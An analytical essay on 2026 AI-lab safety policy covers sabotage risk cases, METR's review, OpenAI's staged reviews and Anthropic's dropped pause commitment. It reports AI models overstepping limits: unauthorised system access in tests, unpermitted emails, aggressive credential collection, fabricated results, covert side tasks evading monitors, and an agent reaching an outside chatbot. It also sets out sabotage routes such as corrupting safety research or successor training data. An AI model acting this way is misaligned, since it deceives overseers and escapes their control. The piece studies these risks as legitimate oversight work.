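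On 6 October, Anthropic completed another goal, for "world-class internal red-teaming", almost three months early. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes this work as testing the safeguards against misuse of its models, so meeting the goal is little evidence of whether someone could steal the weights.

The company's security failures that summer involved containment rather than theft. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside firm's test environment, which should have kept the models off the internet, had been set up wrongly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed "a failure of operational security" as well as problems with the models' behaviour.

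A configuration error is very different from a top-priority operation by a foreign state. In February, Karnofsky had worried that Anthropic's focus on weights had led it to neglect "unsexy" security work, meaning the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of threats. The July incidents are consistent with that worry, and RAND likewise advised developers to get the basic levels working well before putting much effort into the advanced ones.

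Outsiders cannot easily tell how much progress Anthropic has made on weight security. The company reasonably removes some details from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, and shows the full version to its permanent staff, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Even they could be wrong about whether the weights are safe because, as RAND noted, most highly capable intruders go undiscovered for years.

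## The argument about misalignment as a condition for continuing

Weight security does little to stop a model from sabotaging research its developer gives it. Anthropic's 2025 policy addressed that danger by requiring an affirmative case once a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold.

A security team can test its work by trying to break in, but an argument about misalignment is finished only when somebody accepts it. The length of a pause therefore depends on who judges the argument and what would persuade them. In the formula for a conditional pause, s comes earlier if that person is easily satisfied and never comes if nothing could persuade them.

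### How an affirmative case works

To sabotage its developer's work, a model needs some inclination to do so, the ability, and a gap in the safeguards. In an affirmative case, the developer tries to show that this combination is very unlikely.

The argument starts with a claim about a particular model in particular uses, for example that the model will not sabotage the developer's research in a way that leads to a catastrophe. The developer then lists the ways this could happen, such as falsified safety results or hidden flaws in code. For each one, the developer gives evidence that the model can't do it, has no inclination to, or would not get past the safeguards. Some risk always remains, and the developer has to say how much and why it is acceptable.

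Suppose, using made-up figures for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a model has a harmful goal that testing missed, a 10% chance that such a model could carry out its plan, and a 10% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.05%. But a model whose harmful goal escaped testing is probably also better than most at evading the monitors. If the second and third figures are 50% for such a model, the risk is 1.25%, which is 25 times higher. Much of the effort in making an affirmative case therefore goes into showing that the assumptions it relies on would not all fail together.

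While models are weak, the easiest way to support the argument is to show that they are incapable of sabotage. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic says that a case about sabotage may at first be fairly simple and rely heavily on what the model cannot do. Anthropic expects that later cases will probably also need restrictions on the model, monitoring, and evidence about the model's inclinations. Much of the argument from inability no longer applies to a model that can replace researchers, so the case is hardest to make at about the point where a research threshold requires it.

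### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic practised making this kind of argument for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which it had already deployed. It argued that the risk of sabotage from them was very low but not negligible. In October 2025, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a stronger model in its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. It wrote the report to the AI R&D-4 standard, although it had judged the model to be below that threshold. The report defines sabotage as a model using its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with those systems or the organisation's decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It does not cover harm that people cause on purpose.

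Anthropic considered sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex work and people reviewed everything the models did, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Opus 4.6 was between these two cases. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and it could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, though not reliably.

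The company examined eight routes to catastrophe. In four, the model corrupts AI development from within, by deliberately doing poor safety research, sabotaging particular safety projects, leaving weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or tampering with the data that will train its successors. In two others, it escapes the company or runs inside it without permission. The last two involve sabotage at other AI developers and in governments.

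Much of the case depends on the claim that Opus 4.6 has no "coherent misaligned goal", meaning a harmful aim that it hides and pursues across many situations. If that is true, the model is probably not working against the people who test it, and the rest of the evidence is easier to trust. Anthropic gave three reasons for believing the claim but thought none was enough alone.

One was experience with the previous model, Opus 4.5, which people had used widely and in fairly high-stakes work without seeing warning signs. Opus 4.6 resembled it in training and ability. Anthropic also thought its training gave the model little reason to seek power. To check this, it had Opus 4.5 read the code for each training task and score, from 0 to 100, how strongly the task might encourage power-seeking or broad ambitions in the outside world. Apart from a few tasks that the grader failed to process, none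 scored above 18. This check is somewhat circular because it relies on one Claude model to help clear the next.

Anthropic acknowledged that the argument from experience would not cover all its future models. The argument works only when each model is a modest step beyond one that people already know well, so it weakens if automated research makes the steps larger.

The second reason was that Anthropic had looked for a hidden goal and found none. However, in tests and early internal use, Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without permission, collected login credentials too aggressively, or made up results when a tool failed. Anthropic attributed most of this to overeagerness to finish the assigned task. That reading is reasonable, because the model did not appear to be hiding its actions from anyone who could see its reasoning. Anthropic considered the evidence enough to rule out a coherent harmful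 goal with "high but not perfect confidence".

The third reason was that Opus 4.6 probably could not hide such a goal. In one test, Anthropic told the model to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. It succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason in writing and a monitor was watching, and 16% of the time without written reasoning. If attempts were independent, a model with an 18% success rate would have about a 0.6% chance of succeeding three times in a row. A model that waited for one important opportunity would still have an 18% chance. Anthropic did not regard the test as strong evidence, partly because it had no human results for comparison.

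It also tried a test for models that misbehave so rarely that the behaviour never shows up before release. It failed to draw out the model's full ability in this test and had no confidence in the result.

A model's written reasoning may help expose a hidden plan, but models often leave out what influenced them. Anthropic therefore made a weaker claim, that Opus 4.6 could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. When researchers replaced its written reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, which suggests that the wording contained no secret code. Meaningless filler text, such as a repeated "1 2 3", helped slightly, so the model does some reasoning that it doesn't write down. Anthropic thought this unwritten reasoning was much too limited for elaborate plots.

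The company had also tried its detection methods on models that it had deliberately made to misbehave.

| Models | Misbehaviour | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 | Subtle misalignment, with extensive training to make it hard to discover | People identified the behaviour and its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with special instructions | Ten odd behaviours | An automated audit found seven |
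| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 | Subtle misalignment, from training close to Anthropic's normal methods | The automated audit rated all four as less well aligned than comparison models |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sabotage of Anthropic, without training to conceal it | A person working with an automated auditor caught all three and flagged neither of two harmless models |

These are good results, but all the models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and only the Haiku experiment involved extensive training to avoid discovery. One of the three behaviours the audit missed was a model quietly doing poor research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of skill and worrying to miss in a model that does AI research.

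Anthropic was less sure about a model that takes on a harmful goal only in rare situations. It knew of no way to rule this out, and assumed that Opus 4.6 might have some undiscovered problems of this kind. To protect against them, it relied on safeguards such as monitoring its staff's use of coding agents, checking proposed changes to code, and general security. It argued that with these safeguards, the model's limited ability to plan in secret or over long periods would make serious harm very difficult to cause.

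### What METR made of the argument

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over whether the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic had called this the biggest challenge for its assessment and had taken several steps to make the tests more realistic. It believed it had the problem under control for a model of this ability. METR was less convinced, and it also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. It recommended further work on test recognition and disguised reasoning.

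METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible evidence to consider, but nobody has it before a model's release. A reviewer approving the model in advance would have had to rely on the weaker parts of the case.

The review could not have stopped the release. Anthropic published its case after the launch. METR published its findings on 12 March, more than two weeks after version 3 had replaced the policy that required affirmative cases. By then, METR had also reviewed a revised version of the document, which it received on 3 March and expected Anthropic to publish in similar form.

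### Meeting a standard or reporting a risk

A safety case has to meet a standard, even if the standard is only that the argument must be strong. A developer that can't meet the standard may not take the step the case was meant to justify. Anthropic's affirmative case was a requirement of this kind, although the footnote to section 6.2 would have let training continue with adequate security alone.

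Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic doesn't have to show in a Risk Report that risk is below any particular level. It has to describe the danger from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. It also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses "significant risks in absolute terms", even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Suppose Anthropic estimated in a future report that the chance of catastrophic sabotage was one in fifty. A safety case with that conclusion would fail almost any standard, but the Risk Report could still comply with the policy, as long as Anthropic's leaders decided that the benefits justified the risk and gave their reasons.

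The underlying analysis can be much the same even though the consequence of an unfavorable finding has changed. In a Risk Report covering Opus 4.6, Anthropic again went through the routes to sabotage and added a chapter on automated research.

A Risk Report may also come too late to affect a decision about internal use. If Anthropic determines that a model it is using internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In the next full report, it then assesses whether the decision to use the model was reasonable. Staff could work with an automated researcher for weeks before outsiders saw any argument about its risks.

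A company that only has to report its risk has less reason to talk its estimate down than one that must stop if the risk is too high. At least 200 employees see Anthropic's full report, and outside reviewers, when Anthropic uses them, may have no financial interest in the company. The reviewers' published criticism might embarrass Anthropic into waiting or give a government grounds to intervene, but the policy does not require Anthropic to stop if they disagree.

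### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

OpenAI has moved towards requiring training runs to pass a safety review. In September 2026 it proposed safety cases for training, but warned that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), it wanted several senior people to review each safety case, including the head of a research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each reviewer would be able to veto the training run.

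The managers responsible for a run would also be responsible for its safety case and incident response, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. OpenAI also wanted companies to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading another model's work, so that they could undo its influence. Such tracing would be especially useful in automated research, where one model's faults could pass into its successor.

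*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes OpenAI's November rules for moving a model from research to staff use and then to release. A safety review must approve both the model and its safeguards at each step. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI is prepared to halt training or cancel a release. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

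During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet be trusted to prevent harm. Its argument for training a model is therefore largely about containment. The argument changes when staff start using the model in their normal work, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing this use, it tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it.

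However, the review takes place only when a model leaves isolation, and researchers can already use the model while it is still isolated. OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A company could presumably set a similar number to work on AI research before the model passed its review. The September guidelines would cover the training run but might not cover everything researchers do with the model afterwards.

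Containment can also fail. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's agents sent questions to an outside chatbot during training that was supposed to be offline. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. 日本時事新聞 also describes a newer central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control makes stopping much faster once someone decides to stop, but it does not help reviewers judge whether the model was safe to train.

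### Westover's case against pacing by safety cases

Even a strict review might be the wrong way to decide how fast AI should advance. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticised a proposal that would require a developer to convince outside auditors before deploying a model. If the auditors were unconvinced, the developer would have to halt development until it had answered their concerns. The proposal is stricter than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has adopted, because executives at those companies still make the decisions.

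Westover argued that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. The people judging these cases would therefore have to rely on their own judgement without clear principles, under heavy pressure to let AI progress continue. Westover expected them to approve dangerous models, which companies would then deploy with official backing. Because the cases would be complicated and lack agreed standards, the people judging them could also favour some companies over others.

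Anthropic's account of its own methods supports the first part of this. Its case for Opus 4.6 relied on the model's limited abilities and its similarity to a familiar predecessor, and both reasons weaken as models improve. In version 3.4, Anthropic also warned that once AI can automate research, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommended treating key evidence as possibly suspect. A developer might then need another trustworthy model to check the first, and would have to make a case for that one too.

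Westover's other main objection is that once a company has a model too dangerous to deploy, somebody may steal the model or the methods for building it. This would apply even if auditors had a "magic box" that could predict perfectly whether a deployment would cause direct harm. Westover compared the situation to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A driver who knows exactly where the edge is can still go over it if the brakes are weaker than expected.

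Rivals will also find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, but a company that accepts the disadvantages of slowing down now gives them evidence that it is serious. A sudden pause may leave little time to negotiate an international agreement. Westover added that companies might avoid releasing models or running risky tests if the results could lead to a halt, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

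Westover still wanted risk assessment to inform the pace of AI development, and thought there was already enough evidence that full speed was unsafe. As stopgaps, Westover preferred limits on using recent models or large amounts of computing for AI research. These limits would not depend on anyone accepting a safety case.

### A reviewer with the power to refuse

One possible reply draws on drug regulation. A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to show a regulator that it works and is safe enough, and the regulator can refuse without proving that the drug is dangerous. AI developers could similarly have to persuade an independent reviewer that their models are harmless, well contained or closely monitored before continuing.

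Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy recommends something close to this for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate. Until such a system exists, auditors or standards bodies might make these decisions under voluntary agreements. Anthropic has not given any outside body a veto over its models.

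If Westover is right that no compelling safety case is possible, an honest reviewer would refuse every dangerous model. The result would be an indefinite pause until the science improved, which is what METR suggested for automated research in 2023. Westover worried that safety cases might cause overly long pauses and let an adversary build powerful AI first, but listed this as a minor problem. The larger disagreement is about whether the reviewer would refuse.

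The comparison with medicines gives some reason to doubt it. Drug regulators can point to a failed trial whose design the company agreed to in advance. A reviewer who rejected an AI developer's case as unconvincing would have less to point to, and the developer could call the decision arbitrary. Unlike a medicine, an AI model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test, which was METR's main worry about the tests of Opus 4.6.

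The reviewer would also need authority over training and internal use, because a developer whose automated researcher fails a release review could still use it internally to build a better model. A drug company, by contrast, makes little from a medicine it cannot sell. Drug regulators do have some similar authority, since companies generally need permission before they test a new drug on people.

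A broad safety case could also answer part of Westover's objection about theft. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that even top-tier states and malicious employees could not use the model, or a stolen copy of it, to cause a catastrophe. A reviewer could refuse to let a developer continue if its security was too weak, but this would not protect methods that leaked before the model was ready for review.

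Shared rules might make refusals easier to sustain, because a company that failed a check would know that its rivals had to pass the same one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed that developers show adequate safeguards at each of a series of agreed thresholds before going further. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that they did not specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass. Westover expected commercial pressure to prevail on those details.

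### When an assessment changed a decision

Companies do sometimes act on bad results. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI made this decision without an outside reviewer forcing it, which counts against the view that companies under commercial pressure will always release.

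Withholding a model from customers is weaker evidence about AI research, since researchers can still use the model and train the next one. OpenAI did stop training its most capable models for a time that month, but only after the agent had reached the outside chatbot, so its leaders had something definite to investigate and fix. A reviewer who rejects a safety case has to stop the work before there is an incident, because of doubts about an argument.

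## Why Anthropic withdrew the implied promise to pause alone

A developer that pauses because its safeguards aren't ready cannot make its rivals pause too. The designers of responsible scaling policies allowed for this from the start with a competitor exception, which lets a developer continue without the required safeguards if its rivals are continuing. Anthropic had such an exception from 2023. In February 2026, instead of using the exception, it rewrote the whole policy and stopped promising to pause alone.

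### How the exception widened

Under METR's 2023 proposal, a company could use the exception only by declaring an emergency, and only after trying everything else, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It had to admit that its own scaling was unsafe, describe the danger as immediate, and keep working with governments on limits that would bind every developer, including itself.

Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception, which Williams and Freund trace through later versions. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. A footnote in the second version extended the exception to cases where any other developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower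 its own safeguards, and would invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

An ordinary careless competitor could meet that condition, so the promise to pause was weaker than the main text suggested. But Anthropic did not claim in February 2026 that anyone had met it. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies might set the pace and the careful ones might lose their ability to do safety research. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore relied on its general power to amend the policy, which did not require it to declare that anything was unsafe.

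### What version 3.0 removed and what it kept

Anthropic dropped the promise to pause training until its security was ready, along with the broader commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also stopped requiring an affirmative case for a model that can do a junior researcher's work. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them whatever its rivals do.

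The stricter requirements remain as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic uses them to guide its planning and lobbying, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares Anthropic's own plans with its industry recommendations for when AI can automate research.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
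| States misuse or steal the model | Research projects on unconventional security | A strong argument that neither the model nor a stolen copy would make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even in the hands of leading states |
| Employees misuse the model | Central records of critical development work, which AI searches for warning signs | A strong argument that covers even the chief executive and the staff with the most access |
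| The model pursues dangerous goals | Systematic alignment assessments | A strong argument that the model has no dangerous goals or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic's own plan lists work it can do, while the recommendations demand a result.

The recommendations also assume that safety is easier to achieve when everyone takes part. Anthropic suggests security at roughly RAND's SL4, a level meant to stop the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime. A company acting alone has to defend its model weights against everyone. Companies and states inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats, so each new member would reduce the protection the others need.

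In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence turned out to be ambiguous. American politics had turned against regulation. And the safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible to build without collective action. Anthropic considered defining those safeguards in a way it could easily meet, but decided that this would betray the spirit of the policy.

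The third reason is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic supported it with RAND's judgement on SL5, while Anthropic's own recommendation is closer to SL4. This mismatch weakens the claim of impossibility more than the claim that a pause would have been long.

### Promises that depend on competitors

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research.

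One condition is a clear lead over every competitor, in which case Anthropic will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. If Anthropic is four months ahead and the safeguards would take eighteen months, its competitors could catch up during the delay, so the promise would hold it back for about four months at most. The competitors' progress determines c in the formula for a conditional pause.

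The other is that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. This condition requires strong evidence about all of these competitors. If four out of five had excellent safeguards and the fifth did not, the promise would not apply.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that clearly works better than its own and costs no more to put in place, but it does not commit to a delay.

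As Williams and Freund point out, this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and adopts stricter ones if rivals do, or if it is well ahead. The reversal matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals have, which it expects to happen often. In that situation the old policy kept the safeguards in force, but the new one doesn't require Anthropic to delay.

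Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described these promises as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and did not expect them to solve the coordination problem. He thought a company could not know enough about its rivals' internal models to promise more, and that a stricter rule might force a costly pause that nobody considered useful. If Anthropic found a convincing way to prevent catastrophes from misaligned models, he expected it to publish the evidence or share it privately. If every company did the same, each could confirm that the others were safe, and the promises would start to become binding.

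Version 3.1, in April 2026, added that Anthropic might also pause in other circumstances, which it described as mostly a clarification. Version 3.4 keeps the statement. Anthropic could always pause without a policy allowing it, so the statement gives it no new power, but it does make it harder for leaders to claim later that the policy required them to continue.

Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026, but the company's position on the research threshold had changed by then. On 9 November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold. The next day, it told investors in an amended share-sale filing that "we have met this threshold based on what we expect from future models", as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the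 second is about the progress Anthropic expects.

It is unclear whether this triggers Appendix A. Its promises refer to a particular highly capable model, and the filing does not identify one or give an arrival date. Even if Anthropic is about to develop such a model, it would also need clear evidence about its competitors. The company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

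### The argument against promising to pause alone

Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, before Anthropic published version 2.2, with its detailed promise to pause, that May. He set out his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing for himself and not for the company. Anthropic had presented the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, but Karnofsky saw it mainly as fixing a badly designed policy.

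He had wanted the policies to spur companies into building safeguards, prepare the way for regulation and create agreement about the dangers, and he thought they could do all this without an ironclad promise. A large voluntary pause was never a core goal, although he thought a few developers far ahead of the rest might slow things down somewhat.

One commenter found this hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's 2024 paper on if-then commitments, under which developers would delay their work if safeguards were not ready. Karnofsky replied that all his writing on the subject had relied on governments acting and generally discussed escape clauses. Another reader suggested that he might have wanted policies to promise a pause in order to motivate companies, without believing that a company should pause alone. If so, this approach depended on staff taking the promise more seriously than Karnofsky did.

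A promise to pause takes effect when a developer can no longer show that the risk is low, but Karnofsky expected other people to respond only once somebody could show that the risk was high. He called this gap a "grey zone" and thought it might be vast. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that its models added little to weapons risk. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. A developer that had paused in May 2025 would have spent those months unable to prove that it had a good reason.

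Karnofsky therefore expected that a company that paused alone would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and lose influence, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire people. He compared the situation to a contest in which the leader can most credibly offer a draw. A company that has fallen behind is less credible when it asks everyone to slow down, because it has less to give up.

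Karnofsky also rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing although both would prefer that neither did. He wrote that some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity and not a warning. That does not rule out a prisoner's dilemma, because players in one also gain when the other side holds back. His argument also requires that these companies would refuse a joint pause. OpenAI has since proposed shared safety checks that every developer would have to pass, which suggests that at least one major rival might accept some joint limits.

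Finally, Karnofsky worried about how unreachable requirements affected the company itself. He had felt them put pressure on decisions about thresholds, and he doubted that Anthropic could protect its weights from states in time. He also feared that staff would follow only the letter of rules they thought unreasonable, and that others in the company would come to resent safety work as a whole. He wanted the greatest reduction in risk for each unit of "business pain". He compared the new goals to a runner's attempt at a personal best, which he thought would produce a faster time than an attempt at a world record.

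This depends on whether modest improvements are worth much. Karnofsky thinks they are, and does not believe that disaster is almost certain unless companies adopt dramatically better safeguards. Someone who does believe this will see little value in goals a company can reach without slowing down, and will think a pause is worth the pain.

Anthropic could have kept the old promise and invoked the exception when the time came. Karnofsky did not think this would obviously have been wrong, but he expected nobody would be alarmed and other companies would learn they could scrap a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient. He thought an open revision, made before the company was forced into it, would set a better example. Keeping the old promise would also have left staff working with two incompatible plans in the meantime, one based on what was achievable and the other on what would make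 the risk very low.

### When pausing alone could be right

Karnofsky can imagine several plausible futures in which Anthropic should stop alone, either because of the effects or on principle. One purpose might be to "sound the alarm". Whether that would work depends on the political situation, the evidence the company could present, and who would find it convincing. He has a private document about the circumstances that would call for a pause and has considered adapting it for publication, which Habryka urged him to do. Karnofsky would also not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

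He opposes promising any of this in advance, because he has very little confidence that he could define the right circumstances. His worry is reasonable, given how much trouble Anthropic has had defining its threshold for AI research. But without a promise, the company's leaders would have to decide at the time, when they would have the most to lose by pausing. Withdrawing the promise moves some of the pressure from their judgement about whether a model is dangerous to their judgement about what to do next.

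Anthropic's chief executive has described a different condition for stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Serious doubt about a particular model would not meet that condition. Amodei instead supports legislation to slow the whole industry.

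### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic has a good defence if the policy is judged only by its wording. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and from the second version onward it could lower its safeguards if a rival behaved carelessly.

The difficulty is that, according to Habryka's comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic employees had described the policy more than a dozen times as tying the company to the mast. Odysseus had his crew do this to him so that he could not follow the Sirens. Habryka had raised the subject because he thought Anthropic had already gone back on an earlier understanding that it would not push AI capabilities forward. He recalled that in almost every conversation, employees contrasted any such vague promise with the scaling policy, which they called an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. He made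 an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements to him had been consistent.

Habryka's main written example was Hubinger's 2023 reply to a critic, which said that the policy clearly stated when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger answered that he had only been correcting a claim that the conditions were missing, and had not said they would never change. Habryka compared this to a website operator who assures a user that private messages will never be passed on, then changes the privacy policy a week later and sends the messages to strangers. The operator could truthfully say that he had described the policy correctly at the time, but the user had wanted to know what would happen to the messages.

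Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, but he did not think the case for a breach was complete. He had seen few specific accounts of who promised what, or of who had made important plans relying on it, though he had worked at the company for only about a year. He had always expected such a new kind of policy to change a lot, because other projects of his had become almost unrecognisable.

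The commenter aysja thought people had reasonably expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure altogether. According to aysja, people had chosen careers partly because they trusted the commitment. Another commenter objected to Karnofsky's comparison with his earlier projects, arguing that a project can change completely without anyone having relied on it for their safety.

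Mowshowitz came to a similar conclusion. He thought Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on, but was right to admit this before the promises came due. In his view, the anger that followed was how the old policy was meant to be enforced. Nobody could sue Anthropic for abandoning the policy, so the only penalty was a loss of trust, and the company could not fairly treat that reaction as proof that binding promises were a mistake. He has since read Anthropic's commitments as statements of its current intentions.

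Anthropic did not violate its written policy by amending it. But if Habryka's account is broadly right, employees gave people an assurance that the policy's text did not support, and the company later acted against that assurance. Karnofsky's admission about the false impression makes this account more credible. A company that lets its staff call a policy binding, and benefits from the resulting trust, has made a kind of promise, even if not a legal one.

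### Whether if-then commitments are dead

Habryka concluded more broadly that "If-then commitments are dead." He argued that the "if" had failed because nobody had clear tests for dangerous capabilities, and the "then" had failed because companies would not accept the consequences. He thought people in AI safety had chosen around 2023 to work mostly on conditional promises and the tests those promises needed, instead of directly asking governments to slow AI down. He estimated that this work took about 60% of the field's people and money, and he wanted the field to change course.

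Hubinger partly agreed. He had always argued that voluntary policies would work by becoming regulation. Since that now looked extremely unlikely, he thought people should have less confidence in that route.

Karnofsky replied that the lack of political will had hurt the alternative, an immediate pause, even more. Its advocates had not obtained one either, and he had seen roughly no interest in limiting the size of training runs. He added that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point Anthropic's original policy implied, because researchers would have lost chances to study more capable models and gained almost no safety.

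Habryka answered that he had not been asking for a sudden pause in 2023. He had in mind measures that would slow AI gradually, such as making developers liable for harm, licensing them, or halting data centre construction. He said the closest anyone had come to success was SB 1047, a Californian liability bill. An early pause would have interested him mainly because it would have made later ones easier.

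Neither side's record proves much about the other. If Habryka's estimate is roughly right, direct campaigning had fewer people and less money behind it, so its failure was a weaker test of the approach. Karnofsky could point to laws that grew partly out of the voluntary policies and require developers to publish safety frameworks, but those laws do not require a company to pause. Habryka also withdrew some of his claims about how much the policies had shaped the field, and estimated their share of the work at Anthropic at perhaps 15–20%.

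"Dead" is too strong for the industry as a whole. OpenAI still had an if-then clause for its Critical level in 2026, and that summer it delayed parts of Astra's development while it added safeguards. The word fits Anthropic better, since Anthropic had written the most detailed promise to pause and withdrew it before it could be tested at the research thresholds.

### Whether the new policy is better

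Williams and Freund at first opposed Anthropic's change, but they came to think, roughly, that a company can break a promise and end up with a better policy. Both work at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, but wrote in their own names.

Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, which would let its rivals move ahead. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They preferred the third choice because they considered honesty about what a company will do better than a commitment it won't follow. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause.

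However, the temptation they feared remains, because version 3 still lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models pose similar risks. If it does so when the risk from the whole industry is high, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. As under METR's old exception, the company must explain itself and campaign for regulation, but it no longer has to have tried every other option first.

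Williams and Freund saw real gains in the new Risk Reports, especially because they cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. They also thought the published roadmap made it easier to judge the company's progress. Against this, they listed several concerns:

- Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would attract less public criticism.
- Other companies may weaken their own promises and leave out the reports.
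- Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.
- If only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for strong regulation than it had.

They also thought that, without giving up much, Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying a very capable model. This point is useful because it does not depend on anyone pausing. Karnofsky's objection to promises that a company cannot keep does not apply to a promise to employ a certain number of people.

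The commenter aysja thought the new policy was less safe than the old one. If the prospect of a pause tempted Anthropic to understate the danger, aysja argued, that cast doubt on its ability to govern itself, yet Anthropic had responded by removing the pause. And if nobody could measure the risk well enough to convince others, no company could know that it was acting safely either. Karnofsky had treated this uncertainty as a reason not to stop, but aysja thought it called for more caution. Karnofsky replied that the pressure he described was psychological, like a reluctance to admit a mistake, and did not come from executives. He also denied that a stricter promise is always less reckless.

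Their disagreement depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep its word. If it would never have paused, the old promise could help only by motivating people to build safeguards, and it stopped doing so once the targets looked unreachable. But if there was a 10% chance that Anthropic would have stopped for a year at the critical time, withdrawing the promise gave up something valuable, unless a pause by one company would have achieved as little as Karnofsky expected.

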